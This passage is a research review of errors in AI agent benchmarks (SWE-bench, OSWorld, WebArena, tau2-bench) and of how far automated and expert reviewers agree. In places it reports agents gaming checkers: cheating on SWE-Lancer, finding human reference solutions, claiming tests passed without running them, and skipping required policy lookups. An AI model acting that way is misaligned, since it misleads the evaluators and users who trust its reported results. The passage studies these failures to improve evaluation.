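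The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these 138 problems, or 59.4%. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a capable model had trouble with, and flawed tests are one reason for a model to have trouble. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The true share of flawed problems could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. But o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

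The engineers judged the problems rather than the agents' fixes, so the share of failed runs that were actually successful may not be 59.4%. An agent can write a bad fix for a problem whose tests are also bad. To count false failures, someone would have to read the fixes.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code had to be changed to read type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a function expects. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed with an import error.

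In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description did not ask for. One problem came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent received a description of only one bug, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the bug described and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

A model can sometimes pass a flawed test because it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them was a repair to the Django software, and the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1.

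If no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed problems without such knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published results had already reached 80.9%, so small differences between leading models were weak evidence of which model was better at writing software.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer coding tasks, and audited it a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task.

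The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. This is closer to a rate for the whole benchmark than the 59.4% was, because the filter examined every task. But neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the counts leave out any broken tasks it missed.

Three of the four main types of flaw cause false failures: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth is tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Without these tasks, the totals are 24.7% and 23.3%. The two reviews therefore found similar shares of tasks that tend to reject good work, and differed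 mostly on weak tests.

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives a similar figure. An independent reviewer examined the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

But models can pass many of the tasks that OpenAI calls broken. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, while the engineers found only 482 without a serious flaw. A model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the tasks called broken. Weak tests could explain up to about 69 of these passes. In the others, the model must have satisfied a test that the engineers considered unfair, perhaps by guessing what the test required or by remembering the original code. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

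### Causes of wrong failures

Many false failures come from rules that are too strict about format. The corrections that Gan and colleagues accepted included cases where the answer was in an equivalent format, had harmless extra text, or listed items in a different order when the task had not specified one. On OSWorld-Verified, an agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua in China and name the file after it. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg", "Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but the agent used "Mount Huashan.jpg", so the script marked the run as a failure.

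Rules also recorded failures when agents used a method that the task's author had not considered. In the OSWorld-Verified run where the script rejected shell commands, the task was to change Chrome's language to Korean. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, found an even more misleading case, in which the benchmark listed a request to customise the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible because the built-in options did not allow it. An agent could do it by installing an extension, but the script would record a failure because the expected answer was that the task could not be done.

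Tests can also enforce a choice that the task left open, as in the SWE-bench problems above. One OSWorld-Verified spreadsheet task asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. This case is less clear than the Mount Hua file, since most people would expect the new column next to the others. *Agentic Reward Modeling* treats it as an ambiguous instruction.

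Changes in the environment can make a valid task invalid. Live websites move pages, add CAPTCHAs and change the facts on which a stored answer depends. *Web$hell* (2026) describes a tool that gives agents access to websites and tests it on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that agents answer by exploring a site. The test left out questions whose source pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer. Copies of websites on a private server avoid this problem but can keep changes from earlier runs. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on another web agent, notes that WebArena tasks can affect one another in this way. Gan and colleagues reset the websites before each evaluation and still found at least one task where changes from the previous run may have remained.

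Finally, some tasks are impossible from the start, like OSWorld's battery task. That task accounts for both broken OSWorld runs in the audit by Dong and colleagues.

Whether a broken task belongs in a failure count depends on what the count is for. A run stopped by a CAPTCHA should not lower an agent's benchmark score, but a customer who asked the same question would have received no answer. A company measuring how often its service fails to help customers should include such runs and record the cause.

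### Repaired benchmarks

Some developers have corrected the tasks and rules of existing benchmarks. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 WebArena tasks, about 9% of the total, for errors ranging from typos to contradictions that affected the verdict. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and replaced the rules that searched the reply for a piece of text.

ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* software guide explains the new method. The agent returns a structured reply with separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and any data it found. The code converts each value to a standard form before comparing it with the stored answer. For example, if an agent reports monthly orders for "Jan", "Feb" and "March", the code converts these to "january", "february" and "march", so abbreviations no longer affect the result. This works for dates, prices, addresses and coordinates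 without an LLM judge.

The code now checks what the agent did by reading a record of the traffic between the browser and the website, instead of looking for a particular page element that a redesign could move or rename. Researchers can also use the record to rescore an old run after they fix a rule, without running the agent again. For tasks that cannot be completed, the agent can choose a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of the general "N/A" that the original benchmark accepted.

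*WebArena Verified* tested these changes on one agent and found that they reduced false failures by about 11%. They also removed some false passes. The old rules could pass an agent that opened the correct page but never reported the information the user wanted.

Under the new format, an agent that finds the right answer but returns a malformed reply will fail. That is fair if the instructions state the format. ServiceNow argues that current models rarely have trouble with it, but Gan and colleagues attributed 9 of GPT-5.5's 102 real failures to badly formatted browser commands. An agent that contacts the website without a browser may also leave no traffic for the code to check.

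Better scoring rules cannot help when part of the environment is missing. *Web$hell* reports results for only 789 WebArena-Verified tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 needed could not be downloaded.

OSWorld-Verified and SWE-bench Verified are repaired benchmarks, yet the audits above found many errors in both. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. At least 82 of those still had serious flaws. Some of these flaws became visible only when stronger models produced correct fixes that the tests rejected. A reviewer who sees only the task and the reference solution may not think of those other fixes.

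Dong and colleagues recommend that developers attempt a sample of the tasks before release and test each rule on both acceptable and unacceptable results. They also want developers to publish each benchmark's rate of false failures. Rules would still need review after release, because new agents will find new methods.

### Why an audit of failures can only raise the success rate

A reviewer who reads only recorded failures can change some of them to successes but can't correct runs wrongly recorded as passes, so the number of successes can only rise or stay the same. Removing broken tasks has a similar effect because it takes failures out of the total.

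On WebArena-Lite, the review raised the number of successes from 192 to 239, but nobody checked the original 192. In AgentRewardBench, 16.2% of the passes recorded by the rules were false. At that rate, about 31 of the 192 would be failures, and the total would fall from 239 to 208. The success rate would then be 31.5%, compared with 29.1% before the review and 36.2% after it. The real number of false passes could be lower, as on OSWorld-Verified, where *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports none for one agent.

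Reviewing only some agents' runs also distorts comparisons between agents. Gan and colleagues corrected the scores for GPT-5.5 but not for a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, which they tested with the same memory system and a limit of 25 actions. By the original rules, GPT-5.5 completed 43 tasks and Qwen completed 31. Comparing GPT-5.5's corrected 57 with Qwen's uncorrected 31 would widen the gap from 12 tasks to 26.

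## Audits of runs that rules recorded as successes

Audits of recorded successes can only lower a success rate, so their bias is the opposite of that in audits of failures. Most of these audits concern coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests and human reviewers have rejected from 1% to about 60% of recorded passes, depending mainly on what they required of a fix. False passes may be rarer on desktop tasks, where the audit of OSWorld-Verified described above found none for one agent.

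### Passing code that was not ready to use

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, compared test results with readiness to merge, meaning that a project could adopt the code without substantial further work. For METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. They had also written tests for each task, which the agent could not see.

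The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including 4 that had passed, and judged none of the 15 ready to merge. One of the 4 passing submissions did not correctly implement the core function, an error the tests should have caught. All 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had poor documentation, 3 had formatting or typing problems, and 2 had other problems with code quality.

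METR estimates, in figures it calls rough, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the 4 passing submissions, about a third of the time the original work took. None of the 4 was ready to merge, but the sample is so small that the true share of passing submissions ready to merge could be as high as 60%. Both projects are also large and have strict standards, so the same code might have been good enough elsewhere.

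### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench Verified

In March 2026, METR published a larger review, this time by maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by agents based on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

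The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests because METR had not asked the agents to write proper ones.

Maintainers can also reject good work. To measure this, METR gave them 47 of the patches that people had originally written for these problems. The projects had accepted all 47 at the time, but the maintainers now accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline:

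corrected acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the corrected rate is 50%. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the agents' test scores were 34.9 points higher than their uncorrected acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their corrected ones. These two differences imply roughly the following averages:

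| | Share of all attempts | Share of attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 39% |
| Accepted, after correction | 33% | 58% |

After the correction, about 42% of the passing patches would not be merged, which METR describes as roughly half.

The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches as code already in the project. If this made them more likely to accept those patches, the 68% baseline is too high and the correction too small. The baseline also comes from 47 patches, so its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%, which would put the share of unmergeable passes anywhere from 27% to 51%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

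The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the problem or had bugs, broke other code, or was too low in quality. These reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

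METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 problems and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one problem. The 82 flawed problems in OpenAI's audit don't necessarily contradict this result, because METR did not choose the 31 patches at random and OpenAI's engineers did not review patches.

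METR does not claim that these agents cannot write mergeable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections, and more recent models might have done better. The review also covered only one benchmark and one agent scaffold, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use.

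METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, depends heavily on whether tests or maintainers judge the runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but less confident about the exact values, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

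### Whether an unmergeable patch has failed

There is a good case for calling these patches failures, because someone who asks an agent to fix a bug in a project usually wants code that the project can adopt. Some of the rejected patches also left the bug in place or broke something else, so they would be failures even if the project didn't need to adopt them.

METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. Around 41% of the agents' passing patches were less than 80% of the way there, before any correction, compared with about 15% of the human patches. Fussiness about the last details therefore does not explain the whole gap.

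The argument against counting clumsy but working patches as failures is that the agents were asked to fix a reported bug. Such patches would be successes under Dong and colleagues' principle that a checker should test exactly what the task declares. By that standard, only patches that leave the bug unfixed or break other code are false passes. Most developers also would not say that a colleague had failed because a reviewer requested changes to a first draft.

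An audit can count all runs whose code someone has to repair, or only those that leave a bug unresolved. Both counts are reasonable, but they differ. A team deciding how much work to give an agent needs the first. The second should leave out rejections based only on style, so an audit has to record the reason for each rejection as well as the verdict.

### Tests that miss wrong fixes

Researchers can avoid disputes about style by testing what the code does. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches by three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. An agent can therefore fix the reported bug, break another part of the software and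 still receive full credit.

They then had a language model write tests meant to give different results for the agent's patch and the human one. These tests exposed a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. Some differences may not be errors, because a bug report can allow several behaviours. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong. From this, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' success rates by about six percentage points.

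One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. In a certain mode, creating a point raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the point had none. The agent's patch switched off the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. None of the benchmark's tests created such a point.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the whole benchmark. A language model first wrote tests for code that each fix affected but the existing tests did not reach. It then wrote deliberately wrong versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

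New tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected their new tests and found that the ones for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the original human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Without those 53 problems, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the passes.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one Django problem, the agent had to change how the software passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text, but 25 agent patches did not, so they failed a new test that used a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request does not mention such passwords. A careful developer might have handled them anyway, but the requirement resembles the unstated ones that OpenAI criticised in the original tests.

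Most of the rejected patches seem to have had more basic faults. Two of the researchers examined 100 of them and judged that 47 had wrong logic and 35 were incomplete, handling the main case but missing others. Stronger tests also lowered the agents' scores on 150 problems from the harder SWE-bench Pro, by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

The next table compares the standards researchers have applied to passes on SWE-bench Verified. UTBoost, an earlier project, also added tests, and its result comes from the same 11,041 patches.

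| Standard | Share of passes rejected |
|---|---|
| UTBoost's additional tests | 1.0% |
| All of the project's existing tests | 7.8% |
| Inspection of patches that behave differently from the human fix | about 11% (estimate) |
| Stronger tests, without the 53 problems | 15.2% |
| Stronger tests, after correction | 19.8% |
| Maintainers' decisions, corrected | about 42% |
| Maintainers' decisions, uncorrected | about 61% |

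The studies used different agents, and the maintainers covered only 95 problems, so the differences do not come from the standards alone. Still, UTBoost's low figure shows that an audit can conclude little when its tests find few errors, because the tests may have missed others.

Incomplete tests also affect other kinds of programming tasks. In KernelBench, agents write code for graphics processors, and the benchmark tests it on random inputs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the tests varied the numbers in the input but never its dimensions or memory layout. As a result, the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

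Checks of a final database or file system can similarly miss damage if they cover only what the agent was supposed to change. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking data and files that the task gave the agent no reason to change.

### Correct outcomes without the required checks

A check of the final state can't show whether the agent had good grounds for its actions. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says that he booked this morning. An agent that cancels without looking up the booking date will pass if the customer is telling the truth, but it would also cancel for a customer who was lying.

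Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss or latent failure. They measured it on a corrected version of τ2-bench's airline tasks, using ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code. For each action that changes the database, this code looks up the facts the policy depends on. Their method identifies those lookups and searches the earlier part of the run for them. If the agent made neither a necessary lookup nor another that returned the same information, the action counts as a near miss.

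Agents based on six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. The table counts near misses only in runs that ended in the correct state. The last column is calculated from the published failure rates.

| Agent's model | Runs with a database change | Near misses | Share of runs with a change | Share of all recorded passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17 | 17.3% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14.4% | 10% |
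| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12.1% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 8.6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 12 | 8.4% | 15% |

Qwen2.5 has the second-highest rate in the last column but the lowest in the other, because the other column's denominator includes its many failed runs. It changed the database in 144 runs but ended only about 78 runs in the correct state. The last column is more relevant to an audit of passes.

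Im cites this study as finding latent policy violations in 8% to 17% of state-changing calls, but those percentages are shares of runs. The customers in those runs met the policy's conditions, but the agents had not confirmed it. The check they skipped most often was for flight status. Whether skipping a check violates the policy depends on the policy's wording. If it tells the agent to check a flight's status before changing a booking, skipping the check breaks the rule even if the flight turns out to be available. If it only says which flights a customer may book, the agent took a risk but broke no rule.

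The measurement also depends on deciding which lookups provide the same information. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly, and the researchers used it for their main results. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex found near misses in 17% to 20% of the same runs, mostly because it failed to recognise lookups the agent had made.

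Two later papers report higher rates, but they count individual actions instead of runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that 14.7% to 33.8% of database changes by three agents without additional safeguards lacked a required lookup. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the rates in passing runs were 25.4% for airline tasks and 47.6% for retail tasks. The agents and tasks also differed, so these figures are not evidence that the problem is growing.

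A state check can overlook errors other than near misses. In Im's study, native scoring caught every confirmed forbidden change but passed 13 of the 53 runs in which the annotators found a wrong commitment.

Researchers are therefore building tools that check the steps as well as the outcome. AgentPex, which Sharma, Barke and Zorn describe in *Willful Disobedience*, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then checks the full run against them.

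### Credit for doing nothing

Some tasks test whether an agent will refuse an improper request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, an agent passes such a task if the database stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that these tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that sent only empty replies would pass all of them and score 38% on the airline set, higher than the 35% achieved by an agent based on GPT-4o.

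The agent was right to leave the database unchanged in these tasks, but it should still have answered the customer. A run with an empty reply is a false pass if the task was to handle the request, but arguably a correct pass if the task was only to avoid a forbidden change.

This makes the overall score hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks might complete half the tasks of each type. Or it might leave the database unchanged in every task that calls for a refusal and complete only 19% of the others. Separate scores for the two types would distinguish these agents, and the score of an agent that does nothing would give readers a baseline.

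WebArena has a smaller version of the problem. Its fuzzy_match function accepts an empty reply as a match for "N/A", the stored answer for tasks that can't be completed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this and must_include's loose text matching overstate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In AgentRewardBench, false failures on WebArena outnumbered such false passes.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

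An agent cheats when it satisfies the checker without doing the task as intended. Rules that check only the result record this as a pass. In an extreme case, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them, because the benchmark did not properly separate agents from the material used to grade them.

Evaluators who detect cheating then have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 30 are real successes, 20 are cheating and 50 are ordinary failures.

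| Treatment of the 20 runs | Success rate | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 50% | 50 |
| Exclude | 37.5% | 50 |
| Count as failures | 30% | 70 |

Counting runs in which the agent cheated as passes overstates what it accomplished. Counting them as failures is accurate as a measure of whether the agent did the work, but it may understate ability, since the agent might have succeeded honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Excluding them avoids classifying them either way, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the excluded ones.

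In its August 2025 review, METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original human solution, then checked the agent's other runs on the same tasks and excluded a few more. Its 38% success rate therefore covers only runs in which METR saw no sign that the agent had found that solution.

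## How far expert review can be trusted

Most of the error rates in the studies above are calculated on the assumption that the expert's verdict is correct. But experts make mistakes, and two who read the same run may disagree. When they do, either one of them is wrong or the question is unclear. Agreement is less conclusive, since both may have missed the same mistake.

### Agreement between reviewers

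People usually agree on whether an agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of mobile agent runs on average, close to the 89.3% in AgentRewardBench.

Clearer tasks and instructions may raise agreement further. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), two people examined all 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that runs on live websites. They found that vague or inconsistent wording led annotators to interpret the same task differently. The researchers then wrote guidelines for setting up tasks, handling failures and labelling runs. Annotators who used *Emergence WebVoyager* agreed 95.9% of the time. The guidelines changed several things at once, so clearer wording may explain only part of that agreement. Under the new guidelines, OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded in 68.6% of runs, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. That gap is much larger than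 the disagreement between annotators, so the choice of tasks and standards can matter more than the choice of reviewer.

Reviewers agree less about how an agent behaved. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds tests from records of deployed agents. Two annotators checked each of 100 records for a particular bad behaviour, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. Both found it in 84 records, and the published totals imply that they disagreed on 11 and that neither found it in 5.

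The table compares these studies with those by Im and by Rosset and colleagues. Values marked "about" are estimates from the published percentages.

| Source | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Did the agent succeed? | 89.3% | about 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Did the agent succeed? | 88.4% | about 0.77 |
| Im | Did it handle the task correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 |
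| Rosset and colleagues | Would a reasonable user consider the task done? | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Im | Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.477 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Did it carry out the steps well? | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Min and colleagues | Did the bad behaviour occur? | 89% | about 0.41 |
| Im | Did it comply with the policy? | 74.2% | 0.306 |

The first and seventh rows have almost the same raw agreement but very different kappas. In the first, successes and failures were fairly balanced, so two people guessing would often disagree. In the seventh, a language model had already picked out records that seemed to contain the behaviour. Annotators said yes in about 90% of cases, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 81% of the time.

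### How 74% agreement can give a kappa of 0.306

Im's annotators met to align their criteria for policy compliance, then labelled the 120 runs again. Raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306.

The published statistics for this second round fit only one set of counts:

| | Second annotator: compliant | Second annotator: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: compliant** | 76 | 24 | 100 |
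| **First annotator: violation** | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| **Total** | 83 | 37 | 120 |

(The statistics do not show which annotator was which, so "first" and "second" are arbitrary.)

The annotators agreed on 76 + 13 = 89 runs, or 74.2%. Chance agreement and kappa are therefore:

pₑ = (100/120 × 83/120) + (20/120 × 37/120) = 0.628

κ = (0.742 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628) = 0.306

In the first round, chance agreement was only about 49%. The meeting therefore raised actual agreement by 9 percentage points and chance agreement by 14.

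Kappa may understate agreement when one verdict is common, so Im also reports Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "compliant" verdicts. Here π is 0.7625, chance agreement is 36.2% and AC1 is 0.595. Agreement on the same verdicts can look poor or moderate depending on the statistic.

The counts are more useful for knowing how often agents break the rules. One annotator would have reported 20 violations and the other 37. At least one of them saw a violation in 44 runs, but both did in only 13. After discussion, they settled on 37 violations for the reference labels, 24 of them in runs on which they had disagreed.

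### An automated verifier compared with people

Rosset and colleagues compared people's verdicts with those of an automated verifier, then showed people the verifier's reasons. One expert developed the verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments, checking versions against human labels. Its agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, rose from near zero to about 0.7. Better scoring criteria accounted for roughly half the gain.

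The verifier gives separate verdicts on outcome and process. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

The verifier scores a run only on the criteria that apply to it. If an agent finds the right product and a login wall then stops it from adding the product to the basket, the agent gets full process credit but fails on outcome. The verifier is also meant to penalize each mistake only once. One task asked for the net worth of the person with the longest surname among the members of two pop groups. The agent lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

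The researchers tested the verifier on runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106, with two people per run. The outside annotators first practised on 10 runs. When they judged each run, they saw the verifier's list of criteria but not its verdict. They then read its verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. When people judge independently, this holds for raw agreement but not for kappa. On the 106 runs, the verifier's kappa for outcome was 0.58 against labels that people gave after reading its reasons, but 0.39 against their original labels. Kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. The verifier's raw agreement with people was 79%, almost the same as between annotators.

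The verifier was much stricter than the human annotators, failing 62% of the runs they had originally called successes. After reading its reasons, the annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

Some of the changed verdicts clearly corrected mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, but the list showed a cheaper car. In another run, the agent found the requested neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list. Other annotators may have deferred to the verifier's detailed explanation. To find out how often this happened, a third person would have to review the changed verdicts without seeing the verifier's reasons.

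A newer language model explains much of the verifier's advantage in avoiding false passes. When the researchers gave the older WebVoyager judge the same model, GPT-5.2, the share of failures it passed on the 140 in-house runs fell from 45% to 10%, compared with 1% for the verifier. The upgraded judge rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, while the verifier rejected 32%. Its kappa was 0.43, compared with 0.64 for the verifier. The verifier's design therefore also seems to help, although it still rejected many successful runs.

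### Why people disagree more about process

A reviewer can often judge an outcome by comparing the final result with the request. Judging the process also requires deciding what the agent could reasonably have known at each step and how much a detour or failed attempt matters. This is harder when a website blocks the agent, because one reviewer may consider two attempts enough while another expects the agent to try a different site.

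Turning a score into a pass or fail adds further disagreement. Rosset and colleagues set the pass mark for process at 0.8. Two annotators who give 0.78 and 0.82 have almost the same opinion, but the first fails the run and the second passes it. In their study, annotators' scores differed by 0.21 on average and had a correlation of 0.62, but kappa was only 0.36 after the scores were converted to pass or fail. Min and colleagues' annotators complained that scoring guides written by language models often left the boundaries between neighbouring scores unclear.

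### Disputed labels in AgentRewardBench

Rosset and colleagues also checked some of AgentRewardBench's expert labels. The original experts had labelled 312 of the 595 runs that ended within the step limit as successful. One expert reread a sample of 30 of these and judged 8 to be failures. In the published example, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a mattress advert whose picture was a phone screenshot.

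Rosset and colleagues' expert rejected 27% of the success labels they read (95% confidence interval about 14% to 44%). The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it can't be compared directly with the verifier's rates of 1% to 8%, which are shares of failed runs. The expert was one person using different guidelines, so some of the eight rejections may reflect different standards instead of mistakes. Because the expert read only success labels, the check could not find successes that the original experts had called failures.

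Still, errors on this scale would matter for the comparison between rules and experts. In AgentRewardBench's test set, the rules produced about 98 more false failures than false passes. Correcting a run that experts wrongly labeled a success reduces this difference by one, because it removes a false failure if the rules had failed the run and adds a false pass if they had passed it.

If 27% of the roughly 295 success labels in AgentRewardBench's test set were wrong, false failures would outnumber false passes by 19 instead of 98. The two would be about equal if a third of the labels were wrong, and false passes would be more common if 44% were. AgentRewardBench is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that rules make more false failures than false passes, although audits of recorded failures on other benchmarks still show that rules reject good work.

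### What makes expert labels better or worse

Domain knowledge helps a reviewer notice a plausible but wrong result, but it can also lead the reviewer to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators accepted an agent's list of services at a UPS collection point because they sounded normal, then realised that none of them appeared in the screenshots. Experienced reviewers can also be inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's review accepted only about 68% of patches that their projects had previously adopted.

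Reviewers also need to see everything that could change the verdict. Before labelling began, Im found that the documents prepared for the annotators had cut off some of the results returned by the company's database. The same kind of fault had led a safeguard to reject legitimate orders. Im corrected the documents, but if the fault had gone unnoticed, both annotators would have lacked the same information and could have agreed closely on wrong labels.

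Blinding keeps a reviewer from being influenced by another verdict or by the agent's reputation. Im, Min and colleagues hid the automated verdicts and the model's name from reviewers. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators changed about one in six of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning, which suggests that blinding matters. Such reasoning can help reviewers find mistakes, but researchers should record each reviewer's independent verdict before showing it to them.

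Written instructions settle questions that reviewers would otherwise answer differently. For example, an agent asked to book a table through Resy might use OpenTable instead, which would satisfy some users but not others. Rosset and colleagues assume the user mainly wants the table and will accept another website unless the user says otherwise. Such a rule can improve agreement, but reviewers may then consistently apply a standard that some users would reject.

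Instructions can also change how many violations reviewers count. In the first round of Im's study, both annotators saw a policy violation in at least 30 runs, according to a calculation from the published statistics. After they agreed to forgive mistakes that the agent corrected, that number fell to 13. Neither number is wrong if the instructions state which violations count, but the two measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

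Reviewers can settle the remaining disagreements through discussion, provided that they keep their original labels. While resolving their disagreements, Im's annotators added a rule that an agent must still make a change the customer has fully confirmed, even if the customer then ends the conversation. They applied the rule to all seven relevant runs and recorded their reasons. Without those records, a reader could not tell which labels both annotators had reached independently and which depended on a later rule.

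Fatigue probably makes long runs harder to review, but the evidence is indirect. Rosset and colleagues describe a typical run with 47 screenshots. In another run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement where the source gave 2.8%, and they thought people would probably miss the mistake. Reviewers who see only the last few screenshots would have less to read but might miss important evidence in earlier ones.

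Lù and colleagues describe human review as much slower and more expensive than automated scoring. Im's annotators made 960 judgements over two rounds to label 120 runs, then discussed 80 disagreements. Im paid $6.96 for 240 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3 cents each. There are few reliable figures for how long human review takes per run.

### Whether repeatable rules are preferable

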